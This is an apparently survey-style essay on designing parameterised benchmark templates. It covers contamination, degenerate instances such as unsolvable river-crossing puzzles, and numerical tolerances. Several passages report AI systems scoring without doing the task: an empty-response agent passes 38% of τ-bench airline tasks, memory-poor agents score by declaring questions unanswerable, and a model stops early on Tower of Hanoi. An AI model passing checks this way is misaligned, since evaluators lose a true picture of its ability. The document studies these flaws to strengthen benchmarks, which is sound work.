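Proofs are the hardest problems to turn into templates, because a program cannot grade a written proof by comparing it with a stored one. For 221 of the 522 problems, Gulati and colleagues added a final step that yields a single answer. One original problem is to determine which positive whole numbers have a certain property, and the solution is 1 and every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The modified problem is to find the sum of the first k such numbers, which is 2k² − 4k + 3.

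This allows automatic grading but no longer tests whether the solver can prove the result. Gulati and colleagues found that o1-preview, the strongest model they tested, often reached the right answer using claims it did not justify. A designer could instead state the problem in a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer can check proofs. They would then have to check that each varied statement is still true, since changing a constant can make a theorem false.

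Templates are also hard to write for scientific tasks such as deciding which experiment to run next or noticing that an assumption is wrong, because these tasks do not reduce to a few numbers that a generator can redraw.

The main drawback of handwritten templates is the skilled labour they require. Someone must work out how each solution depends on its constants, then write and test the code. Six volunteers with programming experience reviewed AndroidWorld's tasks, labelling their difficulty and finding more than 30 bugs.

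### Having language models write templates

Rawles and colleagues also used a language model to draft templates for questions about the phone's contents. The drafts had missing or invented fields, parameters that did not fit together and vague instructions. People had to review every draft, but editing one could be quicker than writing a template from scratch.

*EternalMath* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated much more of the work. It turned about 400 recent mathematics papers into 891 templates, using four language-model agents in sequence. The first classifies each paper by subject. The second finds a theorem that gives a calculable result and turns it into a template with parameter ranges, a solution and validation rules. The third translates the template into a Python script, and the fourth runs the script and checks its output. The pipeline excludes proofs and true-or-false questions.

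Further checks follow:

- A validity review removes ambiguous problems and those without a unique solution.
- A search for duplicates removes problems that match or closely resemble those in public benchmarks.
- Several leading models attempt each problem, and the pipeline removes any that all of them solve repeatedly.
- Experts solve a random sample of 100 problems from scratch and inspect the scripts. They agreed with the generated answer in 98 cases.

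Finding two faults in 100 problems is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. The difficulty filter may also concentrate errors among the problems it labels hard. If the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked as failing, so the filter keeps the faulty problem.

One of the published templates shows what the automatic checks can miss. It concerns a network whose points are all possible orderings of n objects, where n is a prime number between 5 and 400. The task is to calculate the network's "energy", a quantity derived from its pattern of links. A theorem gives the answer as 2^(n−1) × (n−1)!, which has 384 digits for n = 181.

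The template's rules check only that n is on a list of allowed primes, that the code runs and that the result is positive. One model that Ma and colleagues tested wrongly answered 4 × 180! for n = 181. A template with the corresponding formula, 4 × (n−1)!, would pass all three checks. Calculating the energy directly for n = 5, where the network has only 120 points, would expose the error, because the correct value is 384 and the wrong formula gives 96. A template is much safer if it checks its formula against a slower, independent calculation on small cases.

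Ma and colleagues put the cost of using language models at under $10 per finished problem, and further instances from the same template cost less. They compare this with Humanity's Last Exam, which relied on nearly 1,000 experts and a $500,000 prize pool. However, the cheaper problems cover only results that a short program can calculate.

### Do generated problems resist contamination?

Benchmark designers often describe generated problems as resistant to contamination, and these problems do largely prevent a model from succeeding by recalling stored answers. Gulati and colleagues simulated contamination by training a model on the original Putnam problems. Its accuracy on the 100 originals that have variations rose from 23% to 80%, while its accuracy on the variations rose only from 12% to 33%. Some of that smaller gain may have come from the 63 variations whose answers were the same as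 the originals'.

The claim is weaker when the model has trained on the template. A public generator can supply as much training data as a developer wants, and designers sometimes recommend this use. Rawles and colleagues note that AndroidWorld's changing tasks suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ma and colleagues say their pipeline could produce millions of training problems. A model trained this way may never have seen the test instances, but it has practised on problems that differ only in their numbers.

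Elkoussy and Perez showed how much this can help by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 examples from 15 simplified templates and then testing it on problems it had not seen.

| Test problems | Number | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same templates, new parameter values | 83 | 4.8% | 67.5% |
| Familiar procedures, new tool names | 39 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
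| Two procedures left out of training | 39 | 7.7% | 46.2% |

The model scored 67.5% on problems that used familiar procedures with new parameter values, and 21 points lower on problems with unfamiliar procedures. A test that changed only the parameter values would not have shown that the model had practised on the same templates. The unfamiliar procedures were probably not harder, since the untrained model did slightly better on them than on the familiar ones. Training therefore taught the model something general as well as something specific to the templates. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test used one small model and only 39 problems with new procedures.

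A model may not need a general method to solve problems from a small template. In the growing-spiral problem, the answer for coordinates up to N is 5N − 2. Anyone who guesses that the relationship is linear can recover this formula from the two published instances, because the answer rises by 13,345 when N rises by 2,669, or 5 per unit. A model that has learned the formula can answer every future instance without using the definition of a growing spiral. One formula also solves every problem from the network template, which can produce only 73 different problems because its published code contains 73 primes.

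Ma and colleagues distinguish test-set contamination, in which the training data contain the exact test problems, from task contamination, in which the training data contain very similar problems. To look for test-set contamination, they compared problems based on papers from before December 2025 with problems based on later papers. Models did almost equally well on both, and Ma and colleagues conclude that widespread rote memorisation does not explain the results. But their pipeline had newly generated even the problems based on older papers, so the comparison mainly shows that possible exposure to the source papers during training gave models little advantage. It cannot show what would happen if a developer trained a model on the templates, and Ma and colleagues accept that some task contamination is inevitable.

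Even with fresh values, an agent can also solve a task from memory if the required actions stay the same. When D'Oro and colleagues replayed recorded clicks in DigiWorld, their benchmark of varied phone apps, the few successes came on tasks such as opening the contacts list or logging out, where the right button is in the same place in every instance.

### Secret seeds, secret templates and more varied structure

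Keeping the seeds secret is the easiest way to stop developers from generating the test problems in advance. The benchmark's operator publishes the generator but generates the final test from seeds that nobody else knows. The seeds must be hard to guess. If they ran only from 1 to 10,000, a developer could generate every possible problem.

PARAMETR-Bench includes a long-term test for memorisation. In 2026 its creator published one set of seeds with the generated data, hoping it would enter future models' training, and kept an equivalent set private. If later models do better on the public seeds, they have probably memorised those instances. Each set has four seeds for each of four tasks, so only a large difference would be detectable. Equal scores would also be ambiguous, because training on the generator would improve results on both sets.

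Secret templates address that problem. The two procedures that Elkoussy and Perez left out of training served this purpose on a small scale. However, outsiders cannot find faults in a template they cannot read. Ma and colleagues propose adding new templates from new papers, perhaps every month. Each batch would be unfamiliar at first, and the operator could publish it for inspection after the test.

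More varied structure makes any single formula or recording less useful. DigiWorld varies tasks in several ways, giving more than 3.2 million combinations from 387 task templates. Changing one of these at a time shifted success rates by 9 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the kind of variation and the model. AndroidWorld, by contrast, mainly varies the task's parameters.

Changing the colour scheme leaves the steps for booking a flight the same, so to test whether an agent can work out a new procedure, the designer has to vary the procedure, for example by adding branches and loops or joining tasks together. DigiWorld includes 83 tasks made by combining simpler ones. Each new combination also creates more ways for the template to produce a faulty problem, such as an instruction to transfer more money than the account holds.

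## Parameter values that make a problem unsolvable, trivial or different

A degenerate instance is a task whose parameter values leave it with no answer, several answers, a trivial answer or a structure the designer did not intend. One example is a task that asks an agent to transfer more money than the account holds.

Degenerate instances occur mostly among generated variants, because people have usually solved the source problem but have not checked every variant. These instances create false signs of memorisation, and they can also raise an agent's score if the new values let it pass without solving anything.

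### Twenty-five quadratic equations

Suppose the source problem is "Give the larger root of x² + 5x + 4 = 0". The roots are −4 and −1, so the answer is −1. A designer turns this into a template, x² + bx + c = 0, and draws b and c from the whole numbers 1 to 5. This gives 25 possible equations, and the sign of b² − 4c determines whether each has two real roots, one or none.

| b² − 4c | Roots | Draws | Example |
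|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | No real root | 13 | x² + x + 1 = 0 |
| Zero | One repeated root | 2 | x² + 2x + 1 = 0 |
| Positive and a perfect square | Two different whole numbers | 3 | x² + 3x + 2 = 0 |
| Positive but not a perfect square | Two different irrational numbers | 7 | x² + 5x + 2 = 0 |

More than half the draws have no answer among the real numbers. Some square-root functions stop with an error on these draws, which the designer will notice. Others return a special value meaning "not a number", which doesn't equal any value, so the check rejects every answer to those problems. A perfect solver would then score at most 48%.

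The question is ambiguous for the two equations with a repeated root, because an agent could defensibly give that root or object that neither root is larger. Without the word "larger" in the question, each of the ten equations with two different roots would have two right answers, and a check that stores only one would mark some correct answers wrong.

Changing the parameter can also change the solution method. The three equations with whole-number roots are easy to factorise, like the source problem. The other seven need the quadratic formula and have answers such as (−5 + √17)/2. An agent may do worse on those seven simply because they are harder.

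Keeping only the draws with two different integer roots is not a sufficient fix. It leaves x² + 3x + 2, x² + 4x + 3 and x² + 5x + 4, and the larger root is −1 in all three. An agent that has memorised "−1" from the source problem would pass every new version.

Drawing the roots first is better. The designer picks two different integers r and s, then sets b = −(r + s) and c = rs. For example, 3 and −2 give x² − x − 6 = 0. Roots from −5 to 5 produce 55 equations, each with a known answer. Always guessing 5 would be right for only ten of them.

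### The river-crossing dispute

A similar fault affected *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed paper that tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of adjustable size. The Apple researchers chose puzzles partly because they suspected contamination in mathematics benchmarks. Models had done worse on the 2025 edition of an American school competition than on the 2024 edition, although people had done better.

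In Shojaee and colleagues' River Crossing puzzle, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat cannot cross empty. Shojaee and colleagues set k to 2 for up to three pairs and to 3 for more. Accuracy fell to zero as N rose, as it did on their other puzzles, and they concluded that current models may face fundamental barriers to reasoning that generalises.

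Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, give the general rule, which is that the puzzle is solvable only if k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1. For boats that hold at least two people, this gives:

| The boat holds | Solvable with |
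|---|---|
| 2 people | Up to 3 pairs |
| 3 people | Up to 5 pairs |
| 4 or more people | Any number of pairs |

A program simulated each proposed list of crossings and passed it only if everyone arrived safely. No list could achieve this with six pairs and a boat for three, so any model would have scored zero, whether it explained why the puzzle was impossible or broke the rules on its first move. The scores were therefore uninformative. Lawsen argued that models had lost points for correctly recognising unsolvable problems, but gave no transcripts in which they did so.

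Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test on solvable cases only. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each case, with two to 100 pairs. The model reliably solved the case with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and it had little trouble with a boat for two. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where it also wrote the most.

The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four allows a simple repeated procedure. Two complete pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is across. Nobody is ever separated from their own agent, so the puzzle's constraint is never broken, and 100 pairs need only 197 crossings. A boat for three has no room for two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and keep track of who is with whom. Raising k from 3 to 4 therefore makes the puzzle solvable for any N but also removes most of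 the planning.

The results also show that size can be a poor guide to difficulty. With a boat for three, the problem is solvable for at most five pairs, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the five-pair case is so hard because very few sequences of crossings work. In their discussion, they overlook this limit and describe larger groups with the same boat as having more solutions, although by their own rule those groups have none.

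Shojaee and colleagues responded by revising their paper, which now reports River Crossing results only for N < 6. They explain that for larger N the best boat size is four, which changes the structure of the problem and makes it less suitable for testing planning. This is true, but the explanation omits that the cases they dropped had no solution. They also argue that their conclusion still holds because most models already failed at N = 3, which takes only 11 crossings.

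That is a fair defence of part of the original result, because three pairs with a boat for two is solvable and failures there are real. But Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with a boat of the same size, which suggests the failures reflected the models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, more than a general limit on reasoning models.

### Tower of Hanoi: solvable but long

The same paper used the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The puzzle always has a solution, and the shortest takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves while the method stays the same. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and the dispute was about what caused this.

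One explanation is that the models ran out of tokens, the word fragments in which they read and write. Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000. Lawsen estimates about ten tokens per move, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. The models therefore could not give a full answer to any puzzle with 13 or more disks, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those sizes. But eight disks take only about 2,600 tokens. In a first draft, Lawsen put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. Lawsen concedes in the corrected version that the collapse comes well before the limit.

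Lawsen then suggests that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early explains lists that are correct but incomplete, but not wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

Small errors that add up are a better explanation for much of the drop. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all T steps right with probability p^T. Lawsen calculates that at 99.99% accuracy per token, a 10,000-token answer is entirely correct less than 37% of the time. The following table shows the same effect for a hypothetical model that makes 99% of its moves correctly, whatever the size of the puzzle.

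| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The score drops sharply between six and nine disks even though the model is equally accurate on each move. Such a drop may occur only because the check requires a perfect answer and the answer has become long. It is therefore not enough to show that a model has memorised the small puzzles or that its reasoning has broken down.

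However, the formula assumes that p is constant, that an error doesn't make the next one more likely, and that the model never notices and corrects a mistake. If p were constant, the first error would tend to come at the same point whatever the number of disks. But Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. The same model nearly always solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle and failed the 11-move river crossing, which the formula can explain only if p differs greatly between puzzles.

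Several experiments tried to separate these explanations:

- Shojaee and colleagues removed the random element in how DeepSeek-R1 picks its words. It then failed at eight disks, where it had previously succeeded 18.2% of the time. Random word choice was therefore not the cause, but a model without it can still make a mistake every hundred moves.
- They also put the standard method for solving the puzzle into the prompt, and the models failed at about the same point. This is what one would expect if the errors came from carrying out the method rather than from finding it.
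- Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. This counts against output length as the cause but leaves compounding errors as a possibility, since one wrong move still ruined the attempt.

Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they did very well in a small number of trials. But this program is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues point out that it is probably in the models' training data, so a model can pass by recalling it.

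A more direct test would show a model random positions from the 6,561 legal ones in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi and ask for the next move. This would measure p, the probability of a correct move, without requiring 255 correct moves in a row, and few of those positions are likely to appear in published solutions.

### Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing

Degenerate instances can also inflate a score. If "no real root" counts as the correct answer for the 13 of the 25 quadratic equations that have none, an agent that gives this answer every time scores 52% without using b or c.

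Some tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, are impossible on purpose. For example, a customer may ask for a change that the airline's policy forbids, and the agent is supposed to refuse. The check compares the company's database at the end of the conversation with the expected one, and a correct refusal should leave the database unchanged. But an agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks.

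Impossible tasks are worth including because a real customer-service agent has to turn down some requests, but averaging them with the possible tasks makes the score misleading. Suppose 38 of 100 tasks call for a refusal. An agent that does nothing scores 38%. An agent that completes 40 of the 62 possible tasks but also grants every forbidden request scores 40%. The scores are almost the same, although the first agent is useless and the second is useful but unsafe.

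The flight-booking template described earlier includes a step to confirm that an untouched database fails the check. That rule cannot apply to tasks where the agent should leave the database untouched. For these tasks, a designer can require the agent to state that it is refusing and why. The designer can also pair each impossible task with a possible one that differs in a single detail, such as a ticket that allows changes, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly, so that an agent that does nothing scores zero.

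Some trivial instances arise by accident. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, trained small models on puzzles like Apple's, including one in which red and blue checkers have to swap sides. Their best models solved 1.11% of the held-out checkers puzzles of familiar sizes, and in each of these the starting position was already the goal, so the models had not shown that they could play.

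### When a new value calls for a new equation

A drawn value can leave a problem solvable and unambiguous but change the method needed to solve it. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) do this deliberately in *ENGTRACE*, which presents a benchmark of 150 templates for engineering problems. In 92 of the templates, different instances need different lines of reasoning.

In one template, pumps fail at random at a constant average rate. In some instances three pumps work in series, so the station stops as soon as any of them fails. The solver adds the failure rates and inverts the total to get the average time until the station stops. With rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 failures per 1,000 hours, the total is 1.5 and the average time is 667 hours.

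In other instances, two identical pumps work in parallel, and the system stops only when both have failed. If each pump lasts 2,000 hours on average, the first failure comes after 1,000 hours on average. Because the failure rate is constant, the surviving pump is expected to last another 2,000 hours, so the correct answer is 3,000 hours. An agent that had memorised the steps for pumps in series would add the two failure rates and answer 1,000 hours.

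Here the change of method is useful because it tests whether the solver can choose between methods, which changing only the failure rates would not do. The question states how the pumps are connected, and the code calculates the answer with the right equation.

The same kind of change is a defect when the template's author has not planned for it. Another EngTrace template concerns a thin film of liquid running down a surface. Its equation holds only while the flow is smooth, which engineers judge by the Reynolds number. When that number is too high, the equation gives a wrong answer, and the check would fail every agent that noticed the equation no longer applied. The template therefore redraws its values until the Reynolds number is below 1,500.

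Even a planned change of method can mislead someone who compares original problems with varied ones. If the original has pumps in series and half the new versions have them in parallel, a lower score on the new versions may mean only that parallel pumps are harder. Scores should then be compared separately for each method. EngTrace's difficulty ratings do not allow this directly, because a template with several lines of reasoning gets a single rating based on the median. Gull and colleagues take 15 instances per template and rotate through the lines of reasoning so that a rare one is not left out by chance, although 18 templates have more variety than 15 instances can cover.

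Uneven results within a template are weak evidence that its instances need different methods. The share of templates that a model solved in all 15 instances ranged from 31% to 90%. Even on the 58 templates with only one line of reasoning, the models solved some instances and failed others in 7% to 59% of cases. Experts who read a sample of the wrong answers attributed most of them to calculation slips.

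### Checking every instance

The simplest check is a precondition, a test that the drawn values must pass before the template generates the question. For the quadratic it is b² − 4c > 0, and for the bank transfer it is that the amount does not exceed the balance. The precondition is less obvious for some puzzles, such as measuring out water with two jugs. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that the target must be no larger than the bigger jug and divisible by the greatest common divisor of the two capacities. Jugs of 4 and 6 litres cannot measure 3 litres, because every reachable amount is even.

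Preconditions matter most when the designer cannot see the data in advance. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has an agent play a game and then generates questions about what happened to it. One template produces the question "At which step did you first collect diamond?", which has an answer only if the agent collected a diamond. Each template includes such conditions explicitly, and the generator checks them against the record of the game. It also deliberately violates them to produce questions that it labels unanswerable.

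Where no simple rule exists, the designer can run a reference solver on every instance. For river crossings, the solver lists every position reachable in one crossing, then in two, and so on, until it either reaches the goal by a shortest solution or runs out of new positions, which means the puzzle is impossible. Six pairs and a boat have at most 2^13 = 8,192 arrangements, so a computer can search them all almost instantly. Mannem and colleagues ran such a search and confirmed that a two-person boat cannot get more than three pairs across, and a three-person boat cannot get more than five across.

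If a solver stops after a fixed number of steps without finding a solution, the problem may still be solvable. Mannem and colleagues limit their search in a block-stacking puzzle, and to allow for failures they generate three times as many puzzles as they need and keep the first ones solved. Discarding problems this way can change the mix that remains. A solver can also return an answer that is too sensitive to rounding to score reliably.

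The reference solver also has to be independent of the template's own code. EngTrace used three human experts as its reference solvers. Software first generated 500 instances of each template and confirmed that every printed calculation followed from its own numbers. The experts then solved an instance of each template by hand before seeing the stored solution. Of 504 comparable answers, 459 came within 1% of the stored one, and the expert rejected the item in 44 of the 45 mismatches. A majority of the experts also rejected 15 of the 147 templates that a panel of language models had passed.

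Some faults do not show up in the arithmetic. In the fifth round of review, an expert rejected a template whose calculation was correct but whose experiment was impossible, because the organic compounds being compressed would already have decomposed at the temperatures given.

To test whether an answer is unique, the designer can find one solution, forbid it and run the solver again. If there is a second solution, they can add a condition that excludes it, as the flight-booking template does by requiring one flight to be strictly better than the rest. Or they can accept any answer that meets the stated conditions. Apple's simulators accept any legal sequence of moves that reaches the goal, and EMemBench gives credit for any of several acceptable answers. Solvers work on the formal problem, so they won't detect ambiguities in the wording, such as an added sentence that may or may not be relevant.

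The prompt's wording also has to match the check. Lawsen noticed that Apple's prompt for a block-stacking puzzle asked for the shortest sequence of moves, while the check accepted any valid sequence. A model that followed the prompt was therefore working on a much harder problem than the one the check graded. The revised paper's prompt no longer asks for the shortest sequence.

Impossible cases that remain after these checks should be deliberate, with "no solution" stored as the correct answer and scoring that does not reward giving up. EMemBench's results show why the scoring matters. With its whole game history in the prompt, GPT-5.1 scored 76.7 on questions about a single event and 46.9 on deliberately misleading ones. When it relied on a memory tool called Mem0, it scored 43.4 and 92.1. The most likely reason is that an agent that remembers little often replies that a question has no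 answer, which is usually correct for misleading questions.

Li and colleagues therefore report a second measure, F1, alongside accuracy. Precision is the share of correct answers among the questions the agent tries to answer, recall is the share of correct answers among the questions that have one, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Applied to the 25 quadratic equations, with a repeated root counted as a valid answer, the two measures give:

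| Agent | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no real root" | 52% | 0 |
| Solves the 12 solvable equations and invents roots for the other 13 | 48% | 0.65 |
| Solves the 12 and recognises the other 13 as impossible | 100% | 1 |

Accuracy ranks the agent that never solves anything above the one that solves every solvable equation. F1 reverses that order, but separate scores for solvable and impossible equations would show directly what each agent gets wrong.

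## Numerical conditioning, error tolerances and discarded draws

A problem with exactly one answer can still be a bad test if a tiny change in its numbers greatly changes the answer. Templates for scientific problems easily produce such draws. They are hard to spot because the reference solver still returns an ordinary-looking number.

### Two nearly parallel lines

Suppose a template produces this pair of equations, where ε is a small number that it draws:

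```
x +       y = 2
x + (1 + ε)y = 2 + ε
```

Subtracting the top equation from the bottom one gives εy = ε, so the answer is x = 1, y = 1 for any nonzero ε.

With ε = 10⁻⁶, suppose the bottom right-hand side rises by 10⁻⁶, from 2.000001 to 2.000002. The subtraction then gives 10⁻⁶y = 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the answer becomes x = 0, y = 2. The two equations describe nearly parallel lines, so a slight shift in one moves their crossing point a long way.

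The condition number measures this sensitivity as the largest factor by which a small relative error in the inputs can grow in the answer. Here the largest right-hand side changed by about 0.00005% and the answer by 100%, a factor of about 2 million. Lowering the top right-hand side by 10⁻⁶ as well moves the answer to about (−1, 3), a 200% change for an input error of the same size. That factor of 4 million is the largest possible. For errors in the right-hand sides, the condition number of this system is (2 + ε)²/ε, or about 4/ε when ε is small.

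Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a computer can still solve this system to about nine digits. Rounding in the prompt is more likely to cause errors. If the prompt prints the coefficient 1.000001 in full but rounds the bottom right-hand side to 2.00000, the correct answer to the printed problem is (2, 0), while the stored answer is still (1, 1). The benchmark then fails an agent that solves the printed equations correctly and passes one that has memorised "(1, 1)". The designer can prevent this by rounding the drawn values before calculating the stored answer.

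Measured data and the agent's own intermediate steps can also introduce rounding, so the check needs a tolerance. The following table is for right-hand sides that are wrong by up to one part in a million and a check that accepts any answer within 1%.

| ε | Condition number | Possible error in the answer | Effect of the 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 0.0044% | Accepts errors 200 times larger than the inputs explain |
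| 0.001 | 4,004 | 0.4% | About right |
| 0.000001 | 4 million | 400% | Can reject a sound solution |

The same tolerance is therefore loose for some draws and impossible to meet for others. If the new instances have smaller values of ε than the original, an agent's score will fall even if the agent never relied on memory.

A check could instead substitute the agent's answer into the equations. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the answer (0, 2) satisfies the original system to within 10⁻⁶, so this check would accept it. Accepting it is reasonable if any pair that nearly satisfies the equations is useful, but not if the task is to find where the lines cross.

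### Ill-conditioned problems, unstable methods and small steps

*Fundamentals of Computing* (2024) distinguishes the conditioning of a problem from the stability of the algorithm that solves it. Quadratic equations can illustrate both.

The equation x² − 2x + 1 = 0 has the repeated root 1. Lowering the constant term by one part in a million splits it into 0.999 and 1.001, so the roots move by 0.1%, a thousand times the change in the input. No solution method can remove this sensitivity, because it comes from the equation itself. A template that draws decimal coefficients for x² + bx + c = 0 and only requires b² − 4c to be positive will accept equations that are almost as sensitive.

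By contrast, x² + 10⁸x + 1 = 0 is a well-conditioned problem. Its smaller root is very close to −10⁻⁸, and a 1% change in either coefficient moves it by about 1%. But the textbook formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so in double precision it returns −7.45 × 10⁻⁹, which is wrong by 25%. Finding the larger root and dividing 1 by it avoids that subtraction and gives the right answer.

Some well-conditioned equations, called stiff equations, need either small steps or a method designed for them. One example is y′ = −1000y with y = 1 at the start, whose solution falls almost immediately to zero. The simplest numerical method multiplies y by 1 − 1000h at each step, where h is the step size. With h = 0.01 the factor is −9, and after ten steps the method returns about 3.5 billion. With h = 0.0005 the factor is 0.5 and the values shrink as they should. Smaller steps also work for an equation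 whose solution has a sharp front.

Choosing a stable formula or a small enough step is part of solving a numerical problem, so an agent that fails to do so should lose the point. But if the prompt does not contain enough digits to determine the answer, the benchmark is at fault.

Chaotic equations need a different kind of check because small errors grow exponentially, so two accurate simulations eventually disagree at every point. Wei, Li and Thuerey (2026) note in *Solver-as-Teacher* that two such simulations can still follow the same physical laws, and measure both the error at each point and how energy is spread across large and small scales. A benchmark can use a statistic of this kind for long simulations, or test only a period short enough to predict.

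### Unfamiliar values are not always harder

Shifting a parameter to create an OOD split may make the problems harder, easier or neither. In the linear system above, dividing ε = 0.1 by 100 raises the condition number from 44 to 4,004, while multiplying ε by the same factor lowers it to 14.

Examples of this appear in research on learned solvers, which are neural networks trained to predict how a physical system will change. These solvers are not language-model agents, so their results cannot show how much an agent's score would fall.

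Wei and colleagues tested such networks on simulated fluids with unfamiliar properties. In one set of tests they halved the viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing, from 0.01 to 0.005. Their conventional solver then needed 40 sub-steps per time step instead of 20 to stay stable. In the three-dimensional version, the average error of networks trained with their main method rose from 0.129 to 0.193. Unfamiliarity may explain part of this rise, but the equation had also become harder to solve. In a test with a different flow, they doubled the viscosity to 0.02 and listed no change in sub-steps. The error then rose only from 0.030 to 0.037.

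Even the direction of a change in error can be misleading. Wei and colleagues strengthened one term by a third in a chaotic equation that describes flame fronts, and the average error of the same method in three dimensions fell from 0.224 to 0.192. But strengthening that term also shrinks the solution by a quarter, so the error probably rose by about 14% relative to the size of the solution.

In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated two kinds of shift. For each of eight equations, they built a 5 × 5 grid of tests that varied how much the system changes between frames and how complex its starting state is. They kept the equations' coefficients the same. Training covered three of the 25 cells.

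For the wave equation, error was about nine times that on familiar cells when the change between frames was above or below the training range. Smaller changes ought to be easier to predict, so unfamiliarity is the likelier explanation for the error below the range. For three other equations, some unfamiliar cells had about the same error as the familiar ones or less, especially when the starting state was simple. A benchmark therefore has to measure a test's difficulty separately from its distance from the training data.

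### Choosing a tolerance

The simplest choice is one tolerance for every problem. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) accepts answers within 5% of the stored value. When the stored value is zero, a 5% tolerance leaves no margin, so the check accepts answers between −0.05 and 0.05 instead.

Scores can depend heavily on the error tolerance. In *QCBench* (2025), a benchmark of chemistry calculations, the best models scored above 42% at the strictest tolerance and above 80% at the most lenient. The models' ranking stayed largely the same, but their scores are hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance.

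A very strict tolerance may measure how many digits a model prints. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) found median errors of about 0.013% for Claude models on one set of engineering problems, mostly because the models rounded their answers to four or five significant figures. A tolerance of 0.01% would have failed more than half of those answers. The prompt should therefore state how many digits the check requires.

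*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) scales the tolerance to the conditioning of each answer. It changes each input by 0.1% in both directions, recalculates the answer and takes the largest resulting factor as the condition number κ. The allowed relative error is then

r = max(0.01, 0.001κ).

An answer with κ = 5 must be within 1%, and one with κ = 50 within 5%. Quantities that can be close to zero also have a minimum absolute tolerance. Multiplying all the tolerances by up to five did not reverse the order of any two models.

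This rule needs an upper limit if a template can produce very sensitive problems. At κ = 1,000 the allowed error is 100%, so an answer of zero would pass. The estimate of κ can also fail. In the linear system with ε = 0.001, lowering the coefficient 1.001 by 0.1% gives 0.999999 and changes y from 1 to −1,000. A designer should discard such a draw or print more digits, because no useful tolerance can accommodate a change that large.

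The same benchmark also sorts wrong answers, labelling an answer a near miss if every quantity is within 5% of the stored value, and a trap if it mostly matches the result of a known shortcut. These labels would help in comparing original problems with varied ones. If the additional wrong answers on the varied problems are mainly near misses, precision is a more likely cause of the lower score than memorised answers.

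*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) sets tolerances by running a conventional solver. Its 645 problems ask models and agents to write programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature vary in space and often in time. For each problem, the benchmark's own solver produces a baseline solution with relative error e_base, and the agent's solution must have an error no larger than

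τ = max(10 × e_base, 10⁻⁶).

The factor of ten allows reasonable differences in method. Solvers of this kind divide space into a mesh of small cells. If the error is proportional to the square of the cell width, doubling the width quadruples the error, which is still within the limit. The minimum of 10⁻⁶ applies to 155 problems. Without it, the problem that the baseline solves most accurately would require an accuracy of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴, close to the limit of double precision.

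The median tolerance is 0.0023, but the largest is 0.49, which allows an error of almost half. *PDEAgent-Bench* keeps these problems because they are numerically difficult, and suggests that future versions could cap the tolerance. Changing the factor from 10 to anything between 2 and 100 did not change the order of the three strongest models. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show that passing the problems with the loosest tolerances means much.

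A large baseline error can also come from too coarse a mesh or an unsuitable method, rather than from an ill-conditioned problem. In that case, the benchmark would accept answers from agents that made the same mistake.

### Checking the reference answer

A tolerance is only useful if the reference answer is much more accurate than the tolerance requires. *PDEAgent-Bench* has exact reference answers for 536 of its problems because it starts from a known solution and works out an equation which that solution satisfies. The other 109 have no known exact solution, so their reference answers come from a solver with a finer mesh and stricter settings.

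To check such a reference, the designer solves the problem at different resolutions and compares the results. Suppose each refinement cuts the error to a quarter, so the coarse, medium and fine solutions have errors e, e/4 and e/16. The coarse and medium solutions then differ by about 12e/16, and the medium and fine solutions by about 3e/16. The second gap is a quarter of the first, and the error in the fine solution is about a third of the second gap.

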